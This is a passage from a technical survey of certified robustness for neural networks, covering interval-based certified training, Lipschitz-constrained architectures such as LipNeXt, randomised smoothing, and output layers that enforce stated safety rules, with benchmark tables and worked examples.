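Both sets of margins are sound lower limits, so any weighted average of them is too. Full CROWN applies linear relaxation to every layer and becomes far too slow for large networks, whereas the backward pass of CROWN-IBP takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass per class. In most experiments β fell from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, so the tighter bound stabilized early training, which then continued with interval bounds alone. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where β stayed at 1, the share of uncertified test images fell from 55.9% to 46.0%.

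SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, makes the box smaller instead of the bounds tighter. As Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, it finds an adversarial input by PGD and passes a small box near that input through the network. The box has half-width τε, with τ between 0 and 1, and its centre x_τ is the adversarial input, moved inwards if necessary so that the box stays within the permitted changes:

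L_SABR = L(−m_IBP(all x′ within τε of x_τ), y).

MTL-IBP, from De Palma and others in 2024, computes the interval loss over the full box and averages it with the adversarial loss:

L_MTL-IBP = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv.

Setting α = 1 gives pure interval training, and α = 0 gives pure adversarial training. SABR's τ has a similar effect.

The verified part of the loss in IBP and CROWN-IBP is a sound upper bound on the worst loss. The total loss is not a sound bound when κ is above 0, because the clean loss can be far below the worst loss. SABR's loss is unsound whenever τ is below 1, since the worst input may lie outside the small box. MTL-IBP's loss is unsound whenever α is below 1. Dividing it by α would give a sound bound, because neither part of the loss can be negative, but that bound may be too loose to be useful. The best MTL-IBP networks found at a perturbation radius of 2/255 in *Rethinking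 Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) used an α of about 0.002, so the bound would be about 500 times the loss.

The training loss of SABR or MTL-IBP therefore cannot serve as a certificate, however low it falls. Developers have to run a sound verifier on the finished network, usually one with branch and bound. They would need that check even after training with a sound loss, because that loss covers only the training images.

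### Why looser bounds often train better networks

Training with interval bounds often produces better networks than training with linear relaxation, even though interval bounds are usually looser. The most successful recent methods all use interval bounds.

One explanation, which Melis and colleagues credit to Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter bounds can jump when the parameters change slightly. In the small network, let x range from −1 to 1 and give the second neuron a bias b, so that y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + b). For the line below the second ReLU, CROWN uses a slope of 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. As b drops past 0, the slope switches and the upper limit on y jumps from about 1 to about 2, although the true maximum barely moves. The interval limit is looser but stays at about 2. Training relies on small changes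 in θ having small effects, so the jumps can push the parameters in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues conjectured another reason, that an earlier linear relaxation restricts the network so heavily that it lacks enough capacity for the task. When they trained a small MNIST network with that method, the weights in one layer stopped growing and then began to shrink once ε reached about 0.2, while the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error stayed fairly stable.

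The advantage of loose bounds depends on the size of the change. Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP certified more CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 if β stayed high until the end of training, but at 8/255 β had to finish near zero.

### Four methods with equal tuning

Each of these methods has settings, such as κ, τ and α, that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Researchers used to publish results for one or two settings per method, so comparisons depended on which settings each team had picked. Kaulen and colleagues instead mapped a trade-off curve for each method, made up of the networks for which no other tested setting improved one accuracy without lowering the other.

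The experiments used CNN7, the field's standard seven-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each method and benchmark, three automated searches each tried 100 settings of the learning rate, the ramp-up length and the method's own parameters, guided by quick, incomplete verification. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked selected networks on the resulting curve, spending up to 1,000 seconds on each test image. Each cell below gives clean and certified accuracy, in per cent, at the two ends of the curve.

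| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.3 / 54.3 to 69.2 / 56.0 | 62.2 / 28.3 to 51.0 / 35.4 | 34.2 / 20.8 to 31.9 / 21.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.5 / 54.1 to 76.3 / 60.9 | 61.4 / 28.7 to 49.7 / 34.8 | 32.4 / 20.7 to 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 83.1 / 60.0 to 79.9 / 64.5 | 59.1 / 28.7 to 54.9 / 35.0 | 42.3 / 23.1 to 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.5 / 62.8 to 79.1 / 64.6 | 58.8 / 32.6 to 51.9 / 35.7 | 39.8 / 30.5 to 39.8 / 30.7 |

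For smaller changes to the input, adding attacks to the loss helped. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP certified over eight percentage points more of the images than IBP, and their clean accuracy was about ten points higher. Of the two, SABR had higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP had slightly higher certified accuracy. Their best settings used very little interval training. SABR's boxes were 1–3% as wide as the full box at 2/255, compared with 30–50% at 8/255. Too little interval training also fails, though. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on the interval loss in a similar method, certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

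Progress has stalled at 8/255. The highest certified accuracies of the four methods lie within one point of each other, and an IBP network from 2021 had already reached 35.0%. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences below half a point as noise because results varied by about that much across training runs with different random seeds. The two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, gave the best results when clean accuracy mattered more.

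Careful tuning raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 from the published 71.5% to 76.8%, and its certified accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised MTL-IBP's clean accuracy about two points above the best earlier results and its certified accuracy about three points above them.

These figures are too favourable as estimates for new images, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their scores on the test set. This is common in the field, and they did it to keep their results comparable with earlier work. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, setting aside a fifth of the training images for tuning. The new curves were worse than the originals for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain some of the difference, but selecting settings on the test set would also make the original curves look better. Earlier published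 results have the same problem.

### Learning from a network that cannot be certified

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, but verifiers can prove little about them. Two methods from 2026 combine the two kinds of training through knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns from the outputs or inner workings of another, the teacher. The teacher is adversarially trained. The student has the same architecture and trains on a certified loss plus a term that penalizes differences from the teacher.

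De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks just before their last layer. It penalises the student if its values there, under attack and within the interval bounds, differ from the teacher's values for the unaltered image. The certified loss is CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP but averages the margins instead of the losses.

AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, compares the final class probabilities P:

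L = (1 − α)·KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α·L_ver.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and x_adv is an adversarial input for the student. Ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the correct class's margin over the others grows, so training always favors a larger margin. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes 90% and 9%, the first term is smallest when the student's scores for them differ by ln 10, or about 2.3.

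| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, no teacher (De Palma) | 79.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 34.9 | 41.3 / 26.5 |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| MTL-IBP, no teacher (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.1 / 64.6 | 51.9 / 35.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

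De Palma trained each CC-Dist and CC-IBP network six times. At the smaller sizes of change, the teacher improved both clean and certified accuracy by more than the variation between runs. At 8/255, it improved only clean accuracy.

Melis and colleagues also compared the two distillation methods in the same software with the same teacher. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of images and CC-Dist 59.8%. But CC-Dist ran with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and it had reached 64.4% in De Palma's own experiments, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The carefully tuned MTL-IBP network, which had no teacher, certified more Tiny ImageNet images than either. Distillation seems to help, but its benefit is no larger than that of thorough tuning.

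None of these methods gets much above 35% at 8/255. Melis and colleagues cite 40.4% for SortNet, which uses a different architecture that limits how fast its output can change.

### From certified accuracy to a bound on failure

Certified accuracy bounds the probability of failure. Let q be the chance that a new image from the operating distribution is misclassified or uncertified. If the network fails on some permitted version of an image, that image cannot have a valid certificate. The chance of drawing such an image is therefore at most q.

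CC-Dist's average results at 2/255 show what makes up q. The networks misclassified 18.4% of the test images even when the images were unmodified. Attacks caused failures on another 11.0%. The attacks failed on a further 6.2%, but the verifier could not certify those images. The worst-case failure rate on the test images was therefore between 29.4% and 35.6%.

Because the test set is a sample, the true q may be higher than the measured share q̂. With n images, the standard error is √(q̂(1 − q̂)/n). For q̂ = 35.6% and n = 10,000, this is about 0.48 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives q ≤ 36.4% with roughly 95% confidence. For the easier MNIST digits with ε = 0.1, AD-CERT certified 98.5% of 10,000 images, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 1.7%. The calculation assumes that the images were not used to choose the network, so the bound is too optimistic for any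 network whose settings were tuned on the test set.

By the rule of three, certifying 10,000 images without a failure would support only q ≤ 0.03%, and a bound of one in a million would require certifying three million without a failure. Kaulen and colleagues' verifier averaged 47 seconds per image on the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, so checking three million images would take about four and a half years on one machine. Ordinary tests would take minutes but try only one version of each image.

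## Networks whose output cannot change quickly

Architectures like SortNet's keep a network's Lipschitz constant small. This constant is the largest factor by which a function f can magnify a change in its input, or the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′|

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

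Suppose the insulin network reads only blood glucose and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.02 units of insulin per mg/dL. A sensor error of 10 mg/dL can then change the dose by at most 0.2 units. If the dose at one reading is 0.5 units below a fixed maximum, the dose at any reading within 25 mg/dL of it cannot exceed the maximum, so running the network once is enough to check that whole range.

### From a score gap to a safe radius

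A classifier's answer jumps from one class to another, so the Lipschitz constant has to describe its scores instead. Let M be the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If someone adds a change δ to the input, the list of scores moves by at most L|δ|. The gap shrinks fastest when the highest score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. Each then moves by at most L|δ|/√2, so the gap loses at most √2·L|δ|. The answer therefore cannot change while |δ| is below

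R = M/(L√2).

For example, suppose L = 1 and the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4. The gap is 0.7, and the safe radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.495. With L = 10, the same scores would give a radius of about 0.05.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each ranging from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. A radius of 0.495 allows one value to change by 126 steps, or every value to change by just over two steps. The ε used in certified training with intervals limits each value separately, so it allows a different set of changes.

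Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that this certificate takes little computation. The network computes its scores anyway, so one run gives both the answer and the radius. It is harder to know L and to keep it small without also shrinking the gap.

### Layers that do not magnify

Networks made of standard layers other than attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, but it is easy to find an upper bound by multiplying the constants of all the layers. This works because if one layer magnifies changes by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together magnify them by at most L₁L₂.

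This bound can be very loose. In the small network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the first layer copies x into two neurons and magnifies changes by √2. ReLU does not magnify changes, and the subtraction magnifies them by √2 again. The bound is therefore 2, although the steepest slope of y is 1. As with intervals, the calculation does not account for the cancellation between the two neurons. The error compounds with depth. Twenty layers with constants of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,300, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful.

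Designers therefore give every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a constant equal to the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Small weights would keep this factor low, but they would also shrink the score gap. For example, twenty layers that each halve every vector would shrink the gap about a millionfold.

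Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. They satisfy WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof that W preserves every length: |Wx|² = xᵀWᵀWx = |x|². Rotations and reflections are familiar examples. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for training layers with orthogonal matrices by where each method imposes the constraint.

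Training can add the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. It sums the squared differences between the entries of WᵀW and I, and is zero only when W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, each step on this penalty alone turns a stretch factor s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But the classification loss keeps moving W away from orthogonality, and limited computation allows only a few of these steps after each update, so W ends up only nearly orthogonal. If each of 30 layers magnified by 1.01, the bound for the network would be 1.35, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 could be false.

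**A formula for the weights.** Training adjusts free parameters θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ always returns a matrix that cannot lengthen a vector. One choice is the matrix exponential Φ(θ) = exp(θ − θᵀ). For a two-by-two matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number a, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a, so the layer remains a rotation whatever value training gives a. The architecture thus enforces the limit as a hard constraint for every θ. Training takes more computation because it must evaluate Φ, and differentiate through it, at every step. For fully connected layers, developers can store W after training, which makes the finished network as fast as an ordinary one. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, often need a Fourier transform or a long series as well.

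Training can also start from an orthogonal W and keep it orthogonal at every step. An ordinary update subtracts a multiple of the gradient, which would generally make W non-orthogonal, so the optimiser instead keeps the part of the gradient tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices and multiplies W by a small rotation. The network needs no special formula to keep W orthogonal, but Brau and colleagues know of no such update that works directly on convolutional filters.

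According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and others proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region. It is not yet known whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier's scores.

### Why training must also widen the gap

An architecture can fix L at 1 and still produce worthless certificates, because a network with tiny score gaps has tiny safe radii. A large gap is not enough either, because multiplying an ordinary network's final weights by ten widens every gap tenfold but also raises L tenfold, which leaves the radius unchanged.

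Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 classifier had a gap of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot rescale its way to larger gaps. Its gap at an image is at most √2 times the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, so training has to move the border between classes away from the images. A simple loss for this purpose is

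max(0, √2·L·ε − M),

where M is now the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and is negative if the answer is wrong. The loss reaches zero once the network classifies the image correctly with a safe radius of ε. Other methods subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so the network has to win by more than that amount to achieve a low loss.

Widening the gap on some images can narrow it on others, and training for large radii lowers accuracy on unaltered images. More training data reduces these trade-offs. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy, and several recent methods train on extra images from image generators.

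### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers do not fit this scheme. They represent an input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, which stand for parts of the input such as pieces of words or patches of an image. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, so a small change in one token can shift the weights on tokens with very large values and change the output a lot.

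Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this makes the layer's sensitivity unlimited. Their argument works even when each token is a single number. Take the tokens 0, s and −s, and let the weight on each be proportional to the exponential of its product with the token being updated. For the token at 0, every product is zero, so all three weights are 1/3. As that token moves away from 0, its output changes at an initial rate of 1/3 plus the variance of the tokens, or 1/3 + 2s²/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and about 6,700 for s = 100, and it keeps growing with s, so no finite L can bound it for every s.

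Limiting the size of the inputs restores a finite constant, but it can be very large. Luo and colleagues cite a bound for n tokens that grows with the square of the input's size and contains the factor n(n + 1), which exceeds a million for 1,000 tokens. A later bound is smaller by a factor of about √n. The bounds for successive layers also multiply together.

Kim and colleagues proposed a different attention layer that bases its weights on distances between tokens instead of dot products. Its Lipschitz constant is finite however large the input values are, but their bound on it still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Developers of current language models therefore cannot simply compute a useful certificate from the model's scores.

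### LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks used to be small, and the gains from enlarging them soon levelled off. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed much of the computational cost by designing a network with neither attention nor convolutions. It treats an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. One block does the following:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
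2. It multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It moves a quarter of the channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and then multiplies by Rᵀ to undo the rotation.
4. It multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and replaces three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shift in step 3 lets neighbouring positions exchange information, as a convolution normally does. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

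Training keeps the matrices orthogonal by updating them with the small rotations described above. Large networks learn in small steps, so a few terms of a series approximate each rotation well. A correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

The ImageNet networks have one or two billion parameters, and the CIFAR-10 networks have 64 to 512 million. The table compares the larger networks with earlier Lipschitz models. Accuracies are in per cent, and "extra" marks models trained with generated images.

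| Test and radius | Model | Parameters | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255, extra | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| | BRONet, extra | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |
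| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt's clearest advantage is its accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at 36/255 is only half a percentage point above that of a BRONet less than a twentieth of its size, though the BRONet had extra training images. On CIFAR-10, an older model called AOL still does better at larger radii without extra data. AOL certified 49.0% of images at 108/255, compared with 45.9% for the best LipNeXt network, but it classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

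Making the network wider seems to help. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, which raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width did not raise certified accuracy.

CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison with interval-based training. Changing every colour value by 2/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 111/255. At a radius of 108/255, the largest LipNeXt network certified 55.8% of images with the help of generated data. The best interval-based networks certified about 65% against changes of up to 2/255 per value, but this guarantee covers a smaller set of changes, since a Euclidean radius of 111/255 also allows a single value to change by 111/255.

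### Certifying by a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing limits sensitivity without restricting the architecture. It takes any classifier f, called the base classifier, and defines a new classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each value has standard deviation σ. A small change to x barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so the share of copies that receive each answer can change only slightly.

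Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how many votes a change can move. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning class for a noisy copy. Among all base classifiers with this p_A, the one that loses most votes when x moves by δ has a flat border at right angles to δ. Its winning probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ),

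where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The class keeps its majority as long as this value exceeds one half, which gives the safe radius

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

A more general formula is R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's probability. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

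The method is closely related to the 1-Lipschitz network. For any f, the transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Adding noise therefore creates a Lipschitz bound even if f is a transformer with no such bound. But the base classifier needs training on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones tends to misclassify the noisy copies.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. It first runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. It then runs f on 100,000 new noisy copies, counts how many f assigns to that class, and computes a lower bound on p_A that holds with confidence 1 − α. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001.

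Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the same answer. The lower bound on p_A is then about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. If only 80,000 copies agreed, the bound would be about 0.796 and the radius about 0.41. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

Even a unanimous vote has a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the chance of a different answer is at most 0.007% by the formula for failure-free tests, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Using a hundred times as many copies would increase the radius only to 4.8σ.

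Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card from 2018. Classifying one without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

### Deterministic and statistical certificates

| | 1-Lipschitz network | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate describes | The trained network | The vote over noisy copies |
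| Architecture | Special layers only | Any classifier |
| Cost per certificate | One run | About 100,000 runs |
| Confidence | Certain, if the bound on L is sound | 1 − α for each image |
| ImageNet at radius 1, clean / certified | 41.0% / 22.4% (LipNeXt, 2026) | 57% / 37% (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) |

Smoothing does better in the last row, although its result is seven years older. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 images, which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points, far too small to explain the difference. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that later versions of smoothing, which use image generators to remove the noise before classification, improved on the 2019 results.

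Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security. With α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 certificates would be false on average. But raising the confidence takes relatively few extra runs, as in failure-free testing. Setting α to 10⁻⁷ would give 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are true. If the vote is unanimous, certifying the same radius would take only 2.3 times as many copies. The 100,000 runs per image are a more serious obstacle, especially for a device that has to respond at once.

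A deterministic certificate can also be false if the program underestimates L. Programs often estimate how far a matrix can stretch a vector with an iterative method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the published code for an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance.

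Rounding also matters for LipNeXt, because it is trained at low numerical precision. Its 32 blocks contain 96 multiplications by orthogonal matrices. If rounding let each multiplication stretch its input by 0.1%, the bound on L would rise by about 10%. Developers can guard against this by computing a sound upper bound on L for the finished network and using that bound in the certificate.

### Stable answers can be wrong

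Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make models secure. A certificate shows that the predicted class stays the same for nearby inputs, but that class may be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same answer would receive a certificate for every image. An attacker can also push an image far enough into a wrong class that the wrong answer may receive a certificate.

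Certified accuracy partly answers this objection, because it counts an image only if the network's answer is both stable and correct. But it measures how often the network succeeds on labelled test images, so it can't show whether the answer to a new image is right. The success rate can also change when the input distribution does. On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt fails to give a correct, certified answer for 77.6% of test images.

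A certificate can still rule out some attacks on a new input. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most ε. If the altered image has a certified radius above ε, the original lies within that radius, so the network must give both images the same answer and the attack has failed. A system that refuses every input with a radius of ε or less will therefore refuse every successful attack of that size. It will also refuse many harmless inputs. At ε = 1, LipNeXt would have to refuse 45% of the ImageNet images it classifies correctly.

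*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to ordinary networks by estimating a local value of L for each input. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, its detectors refused every successful attack tested within the limit, but the formal guarantee covered only 62–82% of these attacks. At ε = 0.5, one detector also refused 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

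Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They also warn that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. These concerns are about how people present and use certificates, not whether the mathematics is correct.

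Their objection to the choice of norm concerns the guarantee itself. If all d values in an input change by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of R covers a change of at most R/√d in each. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a radius of 1 does not cover changing every value by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel also preserves its meaning, but it can alter most of the values and take the image far outside the certified radius.

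## Output layers that cannot break a stated rule

A Lipschitz limit controls how fast a network's output can change, but not which outputs are possible. If the specification forbids certain outputs, the architecture can include a final layer that replaces any forbidden output from the rest of the network with an allowed one. The rule then holds for every value of θ, including the random values at the start of training.

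Standard network components can enforce simple limits. For example, a sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so multiplying its output by the maximum insulin dose keeps the dose within the limit. Rules that link several outputs are harder to enforce.

### Moving a raw output to the nearest allowed point

Suppose an insulin pump gives one dose at once, y₁, and another slowly, y₂, and the total must not exceed 2 units. The points with y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 form a half-space, the region on one side of a straight line. The raw output (3, 1) totals 4 units, which is over the limit. The shortest path back to the line is at right angles to it and lowers each dose by 1 unit, so the layer returns (2, 0).

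For any linear rule aᵀy ≤ b, the nearest allowed point is

P(y) = y − a·ReLU(aᵀy − b)/|a|².

In the example, a = (1, 1), b = 2 and |a|² = 2. The excess is 2, so the layer subtracts (1, 1)·2/2 = (1, 1). If y already satisfies the rule, the ReLU returns 0 and the layer leaves y unchanged. Both a and b may depend on the input, so the limit on the total could fall when blood glucose is low.

Training also has to send gradients back through this layer. If the raw output satisfies the rule, they pass through unchanged. If it breaks the rule, the layer multiplies them by I − aaᵀ/|a|², which removes the part that points along a. In that case, raising both raw doses by 0.1 doesn't change the final output, because the layer removes the increase. Raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the final doses by the same amounts, to (2.1, −0.1). The total is still 2, but one dose is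 now negative, so the pump needs a second rule that forbids negative doses.

### Several linear rules in one step

Repairing one rule can break another. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give a formula that enforces several linear rules at once. Each row of a matrix A describes one rule, with a lower and an upper limit:

P(y) = y + A⁺[ReLU(b_low − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − b_high)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

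Since AA⁺ = I, multiplying P(y) by A shows that the layer brings the value of each broken rule exactly to its limit and leaves the value of every other rule unchanged. With the rules y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and y₂ ≥ 0, the raw output (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), because the layer keeps the second dose at 1 and takes the whole excess off the first. The formula is fast but does not always make the smallest correction. Here, the point (2, 0) also satisfies both rules and is closer to the raw output.

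The formula requires that some output satisfies all the rules and that the rows of A are linearly independent, so there cannot be more rows than outputs. The pump should also have y₁ ≥ 0, but that would give A a third row when there are only two outputs. Without that rule, the layer turns (1, 5) into (−3, 5). For such cases, a second version of HardNet runs an optimisation program on every input to find the point nearest to the network's output in a convex set, which is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

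A hard constraint could make a network useless, for instance by forcing every dose to zero. Min and Azizan rule this out with a universal approximation theorem. Large enough ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. With the layer added, they can still do so for any such function that obeys the rules, provided A varies continuously with the input. The proof shows that the layer multiplies the distance to the target by at most 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A lengthens a vector. For the pump's two rules this is about 6.2, so if the raw output is within 0.01 units of the right doses, the layer's output is within about 0.06. The theorem shows that good parameters exist, but training may not find them.

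### Larger sets, sets with gaps and rules about order

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, find the nearest point in a convex set by splitting the set into two simpler ones. For the pump, their method would add a third number, t, for the total. One set contains every (y₁, y₂, t) with t = y₁ + y₂, and the other requires y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and t ≤ 2. Projecting onto the first takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the second only requires clipping each number. Πnet alternates between the two, with adjustments that steer the result towards the allowed point nearest the raw output. At the solution, one more repetition would change nothing, and Πnet gets gradients by differentiating the equation that expresses this, without tracing back through every repetition.

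Some allowed sets have gaps, so they are not convex. For example, a robot facing a pillar may steer left or right but not straight ahead. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) describes such a set as a union of polyhedra, which are convex pieces with flat faces. A small classifier estimates which piece is nearest to the raw output, and the layer projects the output onto that piece. If the classifier picks the wrong piece, the correction is larger than necessary but the output is still allowed, so the guarantee does not depend on the classifier's training.

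In one test, a controller had to keep a moving point inside a union of two polyhedra while imitating a given policy. A network trained in the ordinary way imitated the policy almost perfectly but often let the point leave the set. Repairing that network after training kept the point inside but raised the error to 0.8, compared with 0.3 for ShardNet. The controller had only three hidden neurons, and Chung and Kousik have applied ShardNet only to problems with few dimensions.

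A rule for a classifier may restrict the order of its scores. Under one rule for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, "clear of conflict" must not score highest when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, add a layer that checks which rules apply to the input, searches for an order that satisfies them all and rearranges the scores to match. For example, if the scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, and the first must not be the lowest, the layer can return 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which keeps the second class on top. The layer keeps the original top class whenever the rules allow, so it can make a correct answer wrong only if the rules forbid that answer.

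Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 broke at least one rule. With the layer, none can break the nine rules that concern order. The networks with the layer matched the test labels on 100% of points, compared with 94.4% for a method that builds safety into training. But those labels came from the original networks, so the result shows only that the layer rarely changed an answer. The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per run, and at most 0.82 on the other benchmarks. The added time depends on the rules and the number of classes, not on the size of the network.

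### Turning "never enter this region" into a limit on each action

A controller chooses actions, but a rule such as "never hit the wall" concerns positions. A control barrier function h connects the two. It gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its border. Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at 10 metres and controls its own speed u. At position s, the remaining distance is h = 10 − s. The barrier condition is

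dh/dt ≥ −αh,

which here means u ≤ α(10 − s). With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may travel at 3 m/s when it is 6 metres from the wall and at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away. The distance can shrink no faster than e^(−0.5t), so it never reaches zero.

More generally, if the state changes as dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u, the condition is

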